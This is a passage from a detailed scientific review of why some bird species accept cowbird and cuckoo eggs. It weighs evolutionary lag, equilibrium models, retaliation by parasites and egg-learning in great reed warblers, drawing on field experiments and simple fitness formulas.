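A small bill may make it hard for a host to eject a cowbird egg. Sievert Rohwer and Carol Spaw, as summarised by Ward and his co-authors, found that most accepting species have smaller bills than most rejecting ones. A bird with a small bill cannot grasp a cowbird egg and lift it out, so it has to puncture the egg first. Cowbird eggs have unusually thick shells, and a bird that stabs at one may break its own eggs instead. If ejection is too dangerous, the host can only desert the nest or accept the egg. Davies adds that acceptance may be the better choice where nest sites are scarce or little of the breeding season is left, as long as the host can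 still raise some of its own young beside the cowbird.

Rothstein had doubted this explanation. He compared bill lengths with the widths of eggs that other birds had removed, and concluded that all or nearly all of the accepting species could eject a cowbird egg. He also made miniature cowbird eggs, about 17 mm long instead of 21 mm, which were easier to handle. Phoebes and chipping sparrows accepted all 17.

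The miniature eggs show that these birds do not reject every foreign egg they can lift, but bill size may still have affected their evolution. A species that could never remove a full-sized cowbird egg would have gained little from recognising one, and it would not start recognising foreign eggs just because one was easier to remove. Rothstein himself thought that ease of ejection might matter, because a bird with a weak, newly evolved urge to remove an egg would succeed more often if it had a large bill.

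Bill size is a poor explanation for why red-winged blackbirds accept cowbird eggs, because their bills are as long as those of many species that eject them. Rohwer and Spaw replied that the blackbird's bill is too narrow, but in other researchers' experiments blackbirds removed wooden dowels of the same size and hardness as a cowbird egg. Ward and his co-authors then tested whether blackbirds would start to reject eggs if accepting them did more harm. They replaced one, two or three blackbird eggs with dummy cowbird eggs in each of 30 nests. Only one dummy disappeared, and a predator may have taken it. Seven nests were left with no blackbird eggs. The birds at these nests had nothing to lose by deserting, but a week later they were all still incubating the dummies.

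This is good evidence that blackbirds do not assess the eggs in front of them. The situation was not wholly artificial, because an earlier survey in North Dakota had found 26 parasitised blackbird nests with no host eggs. It is less clear that blackbirds would gain much by rejecting cowbird eggs. In Colorado, parasitised pairs may raise about as many young as others, and much of the harm comes from the female cowbird removing a host egg, which rejection cannot undo. Cowbirds parasitise about 11% of blackbird nests in the Okanagan Valley. Even if each of those nests failed completely, rejection would take nearly 120 generations to spread, and cowbirds are known to have been common there for only about a century. Blackbirds probably accept cowbird eggs because of evolutionary lag, but selection for rejection may be weak.

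### Old hosts and new hosts

The cowbird's history also allows a comparison between species. Cowbirds rarely go deep into forest, so birds of open country have lived with widespread parasitism for much longer than forest birds, whose habitat people have only recently broken up. *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism* (Hosoi and Rothstein, 2000) compiled records of how often 60 populations of 35 species deserted parasitised nests. Open-country species deserted significantly more often than forest species. Among open-country species, but not forest species, those that suffered most from a cowbird chick also deserted most.

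The second result is stronger evidence for lag. Desertion matches the harm done by parasitism in old hosts but not in new ones. Lag predicts this pattern because new hosts have not had time to adjust, and the pattern is harder to explain by anything except time. The first result could have other causes, because woods and fields differ in many ways that might affect how readily birds desert. Hosoi and Rothstein checked several, including predation, the length of the laying season and kinship between species, and none accounted for the difference in desertion.

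But the comparison concerns nest desertion, not egg ejection. In his 1975 experiments, Rothstein found no clear difference of this kind in the rejection of cowbird eggs. Eastern meadowlarks and vesper sparrows both accepted the eggs, although they breed on treeless plains, where they should have been exposed to cowbirds longest. Hosoi and Rothstein found that few if any species desert because of the cowbird's egg. They suggest that the birds respond to the adult cowbird, and that a greater readiness to desert evolves more easily than the ability to recognise a cowbird egg.

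Some desertion may not be a defence against cowbirds. Clay-colored sparrows desert 59% of parasitised nests, but Ward and his co-authors cite experiments showing that these sparrows desert when they lose eggs for any reason. In *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers*, the warblers deserted 60–70% of nests to which researchers added an egg or a die before laying began. Once the warblers were laying, they deserted only about 6% of the nests that cowbirds parasitised. A general habit of leaving disturbed nests could have existed before any cowbird arrived, so a high desertion rate alone is weak evidence that a host evolved a defence against cowbirds.

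### American and European hosts

Davies extended a comparison by Rothstein to 109 species, using experiments that tested hosts with eggs unlike their own. He counted a species as an acceptor if it rejected less than 25% of these eggs. In the Americas, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts were acceptors, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts in Europe and Africa. Only 5 cowbird hosts had intermediate rejection rates (26–75%), compared with 17 cuckoo hosts.

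Soler (2016), in *Brood Parasite-Host Coevolution in America Versus Europe*, repeated the comparison with more species and found the same pattern. The table gives the rounded percentage of species in each group. Soler classed rejection rates between 20% and 80% as intermediate.

| Hosts | Mostly accept | Intermediate | Mostly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies: cowbird hosts, the Americas | 53% | 10% | 37% |
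| Davies: cuckoo hosts, Europe and Africa | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Soler: North America | 48% | 8% | 44% |
| Soler: Central and South America | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Soler: Europe | 18% | 36% | 46% |

Lag can account for both differences. Cowbirds have met many new hosts, so more of their hosts should still accept parasitism. Cowbirds also tend to parasitise a larger share of nests than cuckoos do, so rejection should spread faster among their hosts and leave fewer species with intermediate rejection rates.

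The brown-headed cowbird's spread across North America cannot explain why acceptance is even more common farther south, where the main parasite is the shiny cowbird, a South American species. Soler's explanation is that cuckoos are a far older lineage, at least 65 million years old compared with about 3 million for cowbirds. But even weak selection needs only hundreds or thousands of generations to spread a useful gene, so 3 million years is ample time. The age of the lineages matters only if the right mutations are extremely rare or if cowbirds reached most of their present hosts long after their lineage arose.

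### Takasu's equilibrium without lag

Takasu explains why some host species show defenses and others don't without invoking evolutionary lag. In the 1993 model of a cuckoo with a single host, parasites become scarcer as rejection spreads, until rejecters and accepters do equally well. *Why do all host species not show defense against avian brood parasitism* (Takasu 1998) extended the model to a parasite that uses several host species.

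Suppose, for example, that three host species share one parasite. Rejecters raise more young than accepters when parasite density exceeds 10 per square kilometre for species A, 20 for species B and 30 for species C. At first every bird accepts and the density is 50, so rejection spreads in all three species. The parasites lose nests and decline. Once the density drops below 30, rejecters of species C do worse than accepters and begin to disappear. If the density settles at 20, all of species A will reject, all of species C will accept, and species B will be a stable mixture. If parasites become more common, more of species B reject and parasite density falls again.

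With many hosts, too, at most one species includes both accepters and rejecters, and every other species either accepts or rejects completely. Which species is mixed depends on how common each host is, but species with lower thresholds always reject at least as much as those with higher ones. This closely resembles the pattern Rothstein found among cowbird hosts, although no species in the model lacks a gene for rejection.

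A specialist parasite produces the pattern seen in cuckoo hosts, because it would die out before its only host reached 100% rejection. The host population therefore settles at a mix of accepters and rejecters, with a higher proportion of rejecters needed to limit the cuckoo population when the host is more common. If the host is scarce enough, rejection never spreads. A survey of many cuckoo hosts should then find rejection rates anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. However, this result applies to parasites without mimetic eggs, and many cuckoos lay mimetic eggs.

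The feedback also shortens the expected lag. Davies and Brooke calculated that, at a constant parasitism rate, rejection would need several thousand years to spread through a cuckoo host. In the 1993 model it takes less than several hundred years, because parasites are abundant while every host accepts. Takasu therefore thinks that most cuckoos and their hosts are close to equilibrium, unless someone can show that parasitism or population sizes are changing.

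People have plainly changed both for cowbirds, and Takasu grants that lag may well explain why some species accept. He proposes a test. If species accept because they lack a gene for rejection, their rejection rates should be unrelated to their thresholds or their abundance. At equilibrium, the species with the lowest thresholds should be the ones that reject. Researchers would need to measure how many young each host loses to a parasite, how many of its own eggs it loses by rejecting, and how common it is.

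Nobody has all of these figures, but a few are suggestive. Rejecting species tend to be large, and Takasu notes that large birds may lose less by ejecting an egg, which would lower their thresholds. Under Rothstein's version of lag, however, large-billed birds also have an advantage, so body size does not distinguish between the two explanations. Rothstein also ranked hosts by the probable harm of a cowbird chick and found no significant relationship with rejection. That counts somewhat against Takasu, although the thresholds also depend on how much rejection harms the host, which Rothstein could not measure.

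The warbling vireos are a more serious problem for the equilibrium explanation. For acceptance to be the better policy at 50% parasitism, a rejecter would have to lose as many eggs by mistake in each unparasitised nest as it saved in each parasitised one. At 79%, it would have to lose nearly four times as many. Even a vireo that could not remove a cowbird egg should desert, since the parasitised nest will produce no vireos and a new one might escape cowbirds. A shortage of cowbirds will not save the vireos either because, as Rothstein and colleagues (2003) point out, common hosts can keep cowbirds numerous while a rare host declines to extinction.

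Evolutionary lag and equilibrium can also occur in the same system. In *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite*, Servedio and Lande modelled cuckoos and hosts whose eggs change in appearance over time. The cuckoo's mimicry usually evolved faster than the host's defences at first, so the hosts lagged until the populations reached a stable equilibrium with imperfect mimicry and rather weak discrimination by hosts.

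### The dunnock and a new host in Japan

The dunnock, which accepts cuckoo eggs that look unlike its own, is the best-known European bird that behaves like an accepting cowbird host. Its acceptance could be an equilibrium only if rejecters lost surprisingly many of their own eggs by mistake. Suppose that cuckoos parasitise 5% of dunnock nests and that rejection saves three eggs. Acceptance would then be better only if rejecters mistakenly removed more than about 0.16 of their own eggs per unparasitised nest, on average. In the European populations that Stokke and colleagues checked, the average loss was never much above 0.07, and dunnocks should find it easier than most of those birds to tell their own eggs from a cuckoo's.

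Lag is therefore the better explanation for the dunnock, with one qualification. A host that cannot safely eject the egg must either accept it or desert the nest, and deserting can be the worse choice. *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host* (2011) describes a host that does worse by deserting than by accepting an egg unlike its own, because predation and parasitism are much worse later in the season. Many of the cuckoo eggs in that host's nests are also laid at the wrong time and do not hatch soon enough to do harm. Nobody has shown that dunnocks face similar conditions.

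Common cuckoos began to parasitise azure-winged magpies in Japan about 40 years ago, according to Jiang and colleagues. The magpies seldom defended themselves at first, but as parasitism rose, they mobbed cuckoos and rejected eggs much more often within a few decades. This looks like the early stages of an arms race, with a new host evolving a defence, but other researchers have argued that rejection increased too quickly for genetic change to explain it. They suggest that the magpies could already recognise foreign eggs and learned to use the ability once cuckoos became a threat.

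The Chinese magpies that rejected nearly all of the quail eggs support that idea, because the researchers had seen no natural parasitism there in at least three years. The species may have evolved rejection against an earlier parasite and kept it. A recent host may therefore have been parasitized before by another species, which complicates any test of lag that relies on the date of first contact.

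### Rejection that outlasts the parasite

Other species have kept rejecting foreign eggs after losing their parasites. Iliana Medina and Naomi Langmore compared 198 species, as Science News reports in *Cuckoos may have a long-lasting impact on other birds*. About half of the suitable hosts that no parasite currently uses rejected every foreign egg, compared with fewer than a quarter of current hosts. Medina and Langmore suggest that hosts evolve effective rejection, parasites then move to other species, and the old hosts keep rejecting eggs.

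Soler makes a similar argument about North America's large songbirds. Eleven of 15 large species reject at least 90% of eggs unlike their own, and many of them are crow-family birds too big to suit cowbirds. Soler suspects that they defeated a large cuckoo or cowbird that is now extinct. The idea is speculative, but it matches the result in Takasu's model that the parasite always dies out if rejecting eggs does hosts no harm. Once it is gone, rejecters and accepters do equally well, and which remain is a matter of chance.

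If rejecting an unlike egg reduces a host's fitness this little, acceptance by a heavily parasitised host is hard to explain as an equilibrium. However, the species that still reject without a parasite may be the ones whose fitness rejection always reduced least. In at least one species, rejection has declined where there is no parasite. Canchao Yang and colleagues compared vinous-throated parrotbills in mainland China, where cuckoos parasitise them, with those on Taiwan, where cuckoos do not. The island birds have lost most of their ability to reject since the two populations separated 2–3 million years ago. Such a slow loss could mean that rejection slightly reduces fitness, or that mutations built up because selection no longer removed them.

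### The ages of cuckoo races

In 1999 Davies proposed another way to test lag, using the ages of the common cuckoo's strains, or host races. If acceptance reflects lag, the youngest races should have the least discriminating hosts and the poorest mimicry. Geneticists could estimate the races' ages from differences in their DNA, but at the time they had not found any such differences.

A 2025 genomic study by Merondun and colleagues shows why the differences are so hard to find. Egg colour passes only from mother to daughter, as the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence explains in *Cuckoos* (2025). A female can therefore mate with a male from any race and still produce daughters that lay the right colour of egg. This mixing erases differences in the rest of the genome. Jochen Wolf, in a statement from LMU Munich, describes cuckoos across Eurasia as almost identical in the DNA they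 inherit from both parents. Researchers can date the races only from maternal DNA.

Maternal DNA does give a date for blue eggs. *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* (2016) estimates that the lineage that lays them split from other *Cuculus* cuckoos about 2.6 million years ago, and that its European members separated from their Asian relatives about 670,000 years ago. In Finland these cuckoos parasitise redstarts, which also lay blue eggs. Davies would expect an old lineage to have a well-matched egg, but this is a single case, and the age of the egg colour doesn't establish the age of the race, because females could have laid blue eggs for two million years before any of them used a redstart's nest.

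Other work makes the dating harder still. Sorenson and Spottiswoode (2025), in *How common cuckoos adapt to multiple hosts*, conclude from the same genomic data that genes from both parents and differences between regional populations also contribute to the variety of cuckoo eggs. *Ecological Context Constrains Host‐Associated Genetic Structure in the Common Cuckoo* describes two groups of cuckoos in South Korea, one on the mainland that lays blue eggs in parrotbill nests and one on Jeju Island that lays whitish eggs in bunting nests. The groups have different maternal lineages, but region, host and egg colour all change together, so the lineages alone cannot show when either group began using its host.

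The 2025 findings therefore explain why Davies's test is difficult, but they do not give its result. The cuckoo race that parasitizes dunnocks would be the most interesting one to assign an age. Its egg is not blue, which places it in the same broad maternal lineage as the cuckoos of many other hosts, including some that reject unlike eggs. If its females began using dunnocks only recently, maternal DNA might show a shallow branch within that lineage, but if they switched without forming a separate branch, the DNA would not show when.

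## Magpies and great spotted cuckoos: acceptance under threat of retaliation

In 1979 Zahavi proposed that a female parasite revisits the nests where she has laid and attacks the host's eggs or young if her own egg is gone. If so, even a host that never mistakes its own eggs for a parasite's may do worse by rejecting, because it would lose its whole brood instead of keeping part of it. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis, although neither bird has to understand a threat. The behaviour can evolve if retaliating parasites leave more young than other parasites, and accepting hosts leave more than rejecting ones.

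Critics objected that attacking a nest takes effort and cannot save the egg the parasite has already lost. Abou Chakra and colleagues (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, answer that an attack can help the parasite's later eggs if hosts respond by accepting the next parasitic egg. But hosts benefit from this response only if many parasites already retaliate, which leaves open how retaliation became common. It may have grown out of an older habit called farming, in which parasites destroy nests that are too advanced to lay in, so that the owners start again and provide a fresh nest. A farming parasite would need only a small change in behaviour to attack the nests that had lost its egg.

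### What an accepting host must gain

Suppose that a host with a parasite's egg raises *a* of its own young if it accepts. If it rejects, it raises *s* young when the parasite leaves it alone, and an average of *v* from a replacement nest when the parasite destroys the first one. If the chance of an attack is *r*, acceptance is better when

*a* > (1 − *r*)*s* + *rv*.

With *a* = 2, *s* = 4 and *v* = 1, for example, acceptance is better only if parasites attack more than two-thirds of rejecters. If *a* is zero, acceptance is not better at any rate of attack.

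Retaliation cannot explain why a reed warbler feeds a common cuckoo chick, because the chick has already killed the brood and the adult cuckoo has nothing left to destroy. Davies points out that hosts of evicting cuckoos would do better to desert and try elsewhere, since they might escape parasitism the next time. The threat of retaliation gives hosts little more reason to accept a cuckoo egg, because a host that keeps the egg will lose its clutch anyway unless the egg fails to hatch. For the same reason, retaliation cannot explain acceptance by cowbird hosts that lose all their young when parasitised, such as the warbling vireos of the Okanagan Valley.

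The great spotted cuckoo (*Clamator glandarius*) is a more promising case. In Europe it mainly parasitises magpies. Its chick does not evict the magpie's eggs or young, but it hatches several days earlier, grows faster and takes most of the food. According to *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, magpie nestlings rarely fledge from parasitised nests in one part of southern Spain. The value of *a* is therefore close to zero there, so acceptance could be the better choice only if nearly every rejecter were attacked and a replacement nest were worth almost nothing.

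### Removing cuckoo eggs from magpie nests

Manuel Soler and three colleagues tested the hypothesis in southern Spain in *Magpie host manipulation by great spotted cuckoos* (1995). They removed cuckoo eggs from some magpie nests, as if the magpies had ejected them, and left the cuckoo eggs in control nests. Predators attacked significantly more of the nests that had lost their cuckoo egg than of the control nests. National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World* reports that more than half of the nests without their cuckoo egg were completely destroyed and that others held smashed eggs or injured chicks. Soler told the magazine that the team had never before seen cuckoos behave as predators.

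The researchers also put plasticine eggs in nests to record the marks left by attackers. These marks and sightings of cuckoos suggested that the attackers were the female cuckoos whose eggs had disappeared. Some magpies that lost their clutch laid again and then accepted a cuckoo egg, so the attacks could benefit the cuckoo.

This is good evidence that great spotted cuckoos sometimes destroy nests after losing an egg, but weaker evidence that magpies accept cuckoo eggs to avoid retaliation. That explanation depends on whether magpies that accept the eggs raise more young over a whole season than those that reject them.

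The behaviour may also be local. Other researchers looked for it in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan and did not find it. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* describes an experiment in Spain from 2007–09 in which researchers replaced newly hatched cuckoos with magpie hatchlings. They saw no sign that cuckoos destroyed these nests, so if retaliation occurs there, it seems to follow the loss of an egg, not a chick.

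### Cowbirds and prothonotary warblers

The best-controlled experiment involved brown-headed cowbirds and prothonotary warblers in the swamp forests of southern Illinois (Hoover and Robinson 2007, *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*). The warblers used nest-boxes that the researchers had mounted on greased poles, which ordinary predators could not climb. In earlier years more than 95% of such nests had succeeded, with or without a cowbird egg. In 2002, when the researchers removed cowbird eggs from 50 nests for another study, only 60% of those nests succeeded.

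They followed this up over four seasons with 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair. The researchers could exclude cowbirds, while changing almost nothing else, by narrowing the nest entrance from 44 mm, which admitted both cowbirds and warblers, to 32 mm, which admitted only the warblers.

| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds enter? | Nests | Nests attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | Yes | 46 | 56% |
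| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Left in place | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Removed by researchers | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

The fourth row rules out the idea that the warblers destroyed or deserted their own clutches because an egg was missing. The researchers took eggs from these nests just as they did from those in the first row, but no nest failed once cowbirds could not get in. House wrens also break eggs in nest-holes, but they do not live in the study area. Cowbirds left alone 17 accessible nests that warblers started late in the season, after cowbirds had stopped laying in warbler nests.

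Nests from which the researchers had removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where they had left it. The cowbirds seem to have benefited from the attacks. When 20 female warblers nested again after an attack, 85% of their new nests received a cowbird egg, compared with 36% of other nests started during the same period.

### Retaliation or farming?

Cowbirds also attacked a fifth of the nests in which no cowbird had laid. Those warblers had rejected nothing, so Hoover and Robinson attribute the attacks to farming. Cowbirds attacked nests that had lost a cowbird egg nearly three times as often as nests that never had one. This difference is the main evidence for retaliation, because the two rates should have been about the same if farming were the whole explanation.

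This evidence is not conclusive, because cowbirds already knew where the parasitised nests were and may have been more likely to look inside them again. If they then destroyed any nest without a cowbird egg, the figures would be much the same. Strictly, retaliation requires the same female to return to check on her own egg, and the researchers did not identify the attackers. The nests from which they removed eggs had held about two cowbird eggs each, so more than one female may have known about some of them.

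This distinction matters less for the warblers than for explaining how the behaviour evolved. A parasitised warbler that ejects the egg is in more danger than one that keeps it, whichever cowbird does the damage. But prothonotary warblers accept cowbird eggs, so without human interference cowbirds would have had almost no rejecters to attack in this species. Cowbirds might have evolved retaliation against other hosts, but a general habit of destroying nests without cowbird eggs could have evolved without any rejecters.

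Hauber (2014), in *Mafia or Farmer?*, compared retaliation with farming in a model where *p* is the parasitism rate, *e* is the share of parasite eggs that hosts eject, and *d* is the share of nests without its offspring that a farming parasite finds. Retaliation is better when *pe* is greater than *d*(1 − *p* + *pe*). In a magpie population where cuckoos parasitise 60% of nests and magpies eject 5% of cuckoo eggs, 3% of nests have lost a cuckoo egg, while 43% contain no cuckoo. A farming cuckoo would therefore do better than a retaliating one if it found only 7% of the nests without a cuckoo.

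Direct observations of farming are accumulating. Knowable Magazine's *Are you my baby?* describes a common cuckoo in north-eastern China that threw a brood of five-day-old Daurian redstarts out of a nest-box in less than a minute. The parents built a new nest about 15 feet away, and the cuckoo laid in it. *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* (2026) reports that another Asian cuckoo removed nestlings from the nests of two host species without eating them, which suggests that hunger was not the motive. In southern Spain, magpie and crow nests without cuckoo eggs failed more often during incubation than nests with them. Farming would produce this difference, but other predators could also have caused it.

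Not all cowbirds retaliate. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, used records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Nests from which the eggs were removed were more likely to produce young than those that kept them, and did about as well as 1,539 nests that cowbirds had never parasitised. The researchers had not chosen the nests at random, but a strong tendency to retaliate should still have shown up. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the cowbird produced any juncos, so these birds would have had little reason to accept even if cowbirds did retaliate.

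Turner and her co-authors suggest that cowbirds may not have evolved retaliation in Virginia because they arrived only in the 1960s and the local juncos accept their eggs. But the warblers in Illinois accept cowbird eggs too. The behaviour seems more likely to vary between places or individual cowbirds. Nest-boxes may also be unusually easy for cowbirds to watch because, unlike most songbird nests, they are conspicuous and stay in one place. Elsewhere, reducing cowbird numbers to protect rare hosts has had no consistent effect on nest predation.

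### Does the rejecter lose over the whole season?

The 60% difference in the warbler experiment applies to a single nest. A bird that loses its eggs early can lay again, which could make up much of the loss. If accepters raise an average of one unit of young per nest, rejecters raise 0.4. If every pair whose nest is attacked then tries again, receives another cowbird egg, accepts it and raises one unit, the rejecters' total rises to 0.96. The accepters' total rises to 1.06, because a few of their nests are attacked too. The difference shrinks from 60% to about 9%.

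Hoover and Robinson thought it unlikely that rejecters would catch up, since cowbirds parasitised most of the replacement nests. The calculation already allows for this, even if no warbler escapes parasitism. But it overestimates how well rejecters do, because some pairs will not nest again and late nests may do worse. Accepters that finish early may also have time for a second brood. The result therefore depends on how much delayed nesting harms the warblers, which the experiment did not measure.

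This is also why models disagree. In Hauber's model, rejecters always nest again after an attack, with no loss of fitness from renesting, and face the same parasitism rate as before. At worst, they accept a parasite in the new nest, as accepters did in the first. Rejection therefore does at least as well as acceptance, however often parasites retaliate. In an earlier model by Mark Pagel and colleagues, accepters have a second brood with a lower risk of parasitism, and acceptance can be stable if retaliation is common and a parasitic chick does little harm.

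*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* describes simulations in which retaliation evolves when many hosts reject, and host and parasite behaviour then cycles. Widespread acceptance could be one stage of such a cycle, in which case neither lag nor a settled equilibrium would describe it well.

### Why Spanish magpies began to reject more

Great spotted cuckoos were probably new to the Guadix plateau in southern Spain, where hunters shot the first known one in 1962. Davies reports that magpies there increased their rejection of foreign eggs by 28% in nine years, while parasitism rose from 40% to 60% of nests. The 28% comes from *Micro-evolutionary change in host response to a brood parasite* (Soler, Soler and colleagues, 1994). The researchers put model eggs in magpie nests and checked five days later whether they were gone. The magpies ejected red-painted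 quail eggs from 61% of 31 nests in 1983–84 and from 89% of 18 nests in 1993, a rise of 28 percentage points. Ejection of models that resembled cuckoo eggs rose from 14% in 1989 to 33% in 1993. Ejection of real cuckoo eggs was zero until 1990 and reached 10% in 1992.

These samples are small, but all three measures rose. This fits poorly with the mafia hypothesis, because more cuckoos should mean more attacks on rejecters and fewer replacement nests that escape parasitism. The magpies still accepted 90% of real cuckoo eggs, but that may be because the eggs look much like their own.

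Parasitism was heavy enough to make evolution a plausible cause, but selection within Guadix is unlikely to have caused the whole rise. For rejection to rise from 61% to 89%, the ratio of rejecters to accepters has to grow about fivefold. At a parasitism rate of 50%, this would take two or three generations if rejection always saved the brood and parasitised accepters raised no young. But a magpie that ejects red eggs gains only if it also ejects real cuckoo eggs. If it ejects one in ten of those, the same change takes about 17 generations, far too many for nine years. Magpies from places with a longer history of cuckoos may also have brought in genes for rejection.

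Jesús Zúñiga and Tomás Redondo proposed instead that magpies are plastic, becoming warier as cuckoos become more common. Soler and colleagues tested this by counting cuckoos. They saw about one an hour at Guadix and 0.22 an hour at Santa Fe, where contact is thought to be older, yet the Santa Fe magpies rejected more eggs. Within Guadix, the team found no statistically significant link between the number of cuckoos on a plot and the ejection of cuckoo eggs. In a later experiment in the same region, magpies did not reject more eggs when researchers made cuckoos seem more common.

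These results are evidence against the idea that magpies simply adjust how often they reject to the number of cuckoos around them, as reed warblers seem to do. They do not rule out slower forms of plasticity, such as learning over several breeding seasons. Soler and colleagues left open both evolution and plasticity as explanations, because nobody had shown that the magpies' tendency to reject was inherited.

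## Great reed warblers: the danger of learning from the wrong chick

A songbird breeding for the first time has never seen its own eggs or young. If it has to learn what they look like, it may accept a cuckoo egg it would reject a year later. The best evidence for this comes from great reed warblers on the Chikuma River in central Japan, which rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs in the 1995 study by Lotem and colleagues. Arnon Lotem also used learning to explain why hosts accept cuckoo chicks. A parent that learns from a first brood consisting of a single cuckoo may misimprint on it and reject its own young in later years.

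### Young females accept more cuckoo eggs

Only females incubate in this species, and yearlings often keep a few ragged juvenile tail feathers. In 1992 Lotem and colleagues reported that 13 of 19 females with such feathers accepted the cuckoo's egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them. Some older females have these feathers too, so the researchers also compared birds by laying date, which tends to be later for yearlings. The table shows how many females rejected a foreign egg early in the season (17 May to 6 June) and in the middle (7 to 27 June) in 1989–91.

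| Foreign egg | Early season | Mid-season |
|---|---|---|
| Real cuckoo egg | 27 of 32 (84%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Model cuckoo egg | 13 of 15 (87%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Warbler egg painted light brown | 33 of 38 (87%) | 22 of 32 (69%) |
| Warbler egg painted dark brown | 19 of 19 (100%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

The difference is widest for real cuckoo eggs, which looked most like the warblers' own, and it almost disappears for dark brown eggs. Nearly every female could reject an egg if it looked different enough from her own. The simplest form of lag, in which accepters lack a gene for rejection, does not easily explain this, because such birds should accept a dark brown egg as readily as a cuckoo's.

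A smaller benefit from rejection does not explain why the young females accepted cuckoo eggs. Cuckoos parasitised 15.1% of mid-season nests and 13.8% of early ones, which is no real difference. When the researchers removed the cuckoo egg from five mid-season nests, four produced young warblers, three on average.

### Do females learn what their eggs look like?

To test whether experience causes the difference, Lotem and his colleagues controlled which eggs each female saw. At some nests they swapped one egg for a dark brown one on the fifth morning of laying, when the female had already seen most of her clutch. At others they replaced each egg with a brown one soon after she laid it, until she had four brown eggs and had barely seen her own.

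Nearly all females rejected the single brown egg, whatever the time of season. When all four eggs were brown, 18 of 19 early-season females still rejected them, but only 10 of 17 mid-season females did. The females that rejected full brown clutches cannot have been removing the odd egg out, because all the eggs looked alike.

Twelve females were still sitting on brown eggs after three days, and the researchers returned one of her own eggs to each. Three of the four early-season females then threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours. Only one of the eight mid-season females ever did so, and she took more than 72 hours. The most likely explanation is that the older birds remembered their eggs from the previous year, while the young ones had no earlier eggs to remember.

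In another experiment, 22 of 32 mid-season females rejected a light brown egg in their first nest of the season. The researchers let 22 others incubate their own eggs for six days, then took the clutch away and tested the females in their replacement nests, where 20 rejected the brown egg. Early-season females rejected it at about the same rate in both situations. The young birds could have improved by growing older, but that would not explain the results of the brown-clutch experiment, in which all the females were on their first clutch of the season.

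A young female that imprinted on four brown eggs, meaning that she learned them early and lastingly, should later reject her own. That would have been the most telling result, but no female did this. Perhaps the females also learned their own eggs in the few minutes before each swap. Or perhaps females are born with some preference for eggs like their own, and experience only refines it. If the same is true of chicks, a parent that has raised a cuckoo might still accept its own young.

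There is also little evidence that warblers permanently accept a foreign egg after seeing it in their first clutch. Of 12 females that accepted a light brown egg in one nest, 9 accepted another in the next. Misimprinting predicts this, but these females may instead have been poorer judges of eggs.

### How long to keep learning

Great reed warblers sometimes lay one egg much darker than the rest, so a female can't always learn from her first egg what the others will look like. Observers scored photographs of 202 clutches for variation in shade on a five-point scale and rated 19% above 3. These variable clutches belonged to 10 of 24 females with juvenile tail feathers and 7 of 40 without. A young female that judged the rest of her clutch by its first egg would therefore risk throwing out her own eggs.

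The 1995 paper calculates how large this risk must be to justify acceptance. Let *X* be the clutch size, *p* the parasitism rate and *e* the chance that a rejecter makes a mistake. An accepter keeps *X* eggs if there is no cuckoo and none if there is. A rejecter with a cuckoo egg saves *X* − 1 eggs unless she makes a mistake, in which case she saves none. Without a cuckoo egg, a mistake costs her one egg. Rejecters and accepters do equally well when

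*e* = *p*(*X* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*X* − 2)).

This calculation is like the one for the reed warblers' break-even parasitism rate, but it solves for the error rate. With the usual Chikuma River clutch of five eggs, accepting is better than rejecting if a rejecter would make mistakes more than 20% of the time at a parasitism rate of 6%, or more than 50% of the time at a parasitism rate of 20%.

The formula also suggests when a female should stop learning and begin to reject. Suppose her chance of a mistake equals the share of her eggs' natural variation that she has not yet seen. At 6% parasitism, she should wait until she has seen about 80% of that variation, which may take more than one clutch. At 20% parasitism, she should start once she has seen half. Young females will therefore accept some cuckoo eggs even if the learning period is the ideal length, and further evolution of the host would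 not necessarily change that.

It is doubtful whether the Japanese warblers learn for the ideal length of time. The local parasitism rate averaged about 15%, and at that rate accepting is better only for females that would make mistakes more than 40% of the time. Lotem and his co-authors estimated that only 10–30% of young females lay variable clutches. They argue that the parasitism rate across the whole region matters more and is probably 1–6%, but nobody had measured it.

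Another finding fits the theory poorly. Among mid-season females, those that rejected the light brown egg had more variable clutches than those that accepted it. Their variable clutches put them at greater risk of a mistake, so they should have been more tolerant. The researchers could not explain this.

The researchers also saw hardly any mistakes. In one unparasitised nest, a female buried one of her own eggs, which was slightly darker than the others. From the number of eggs that disappeared, they concluded that mistaken ejections happened in fewer than 14% of unparasitised nests. But most of the rejecters were older birds that had finished learning. Young females might have made many more mistakes if they had tried to reject eggs, but the researchers could not test this because they had no way to make them try.

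### First-time breeders in Hungary

Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, tested great reed warblers in central Hungary. (They class the Japanese birds as a closely related species, the Oriental reed warbler.) They put a foreign egg in each of 34 finished but empty nests. If the female accepted it, they removed it before the second test. Once she had laid five eggs, they replaced one of her own with another foreign egg of the same type.

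Females ejected 9 of the 34 early eggs and 18 of the 34 late ones. Among the 19 females of known age, only one of the eight first-time breeders ejected any foreign egg, and she ejected both. The 11 older females ejected more, and four of them accepted the early egg but ejected the late one. Older birds seem to remember their eggs from earlier years and then improve further as they see the new clutch.

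Eight first-time breeders are a small sample, and Moskát and colleagues point out that older birds have also had more chances to see cuckoos. Another team studying the same species farther north found no effect of age. The experiment also does not support the idea that a female learns whatever egg she sees first. Females that had already seen a foreign egg in the empty nest ejected the late egg 53% of the time, compared with 54% for 24 females that had not seen one.

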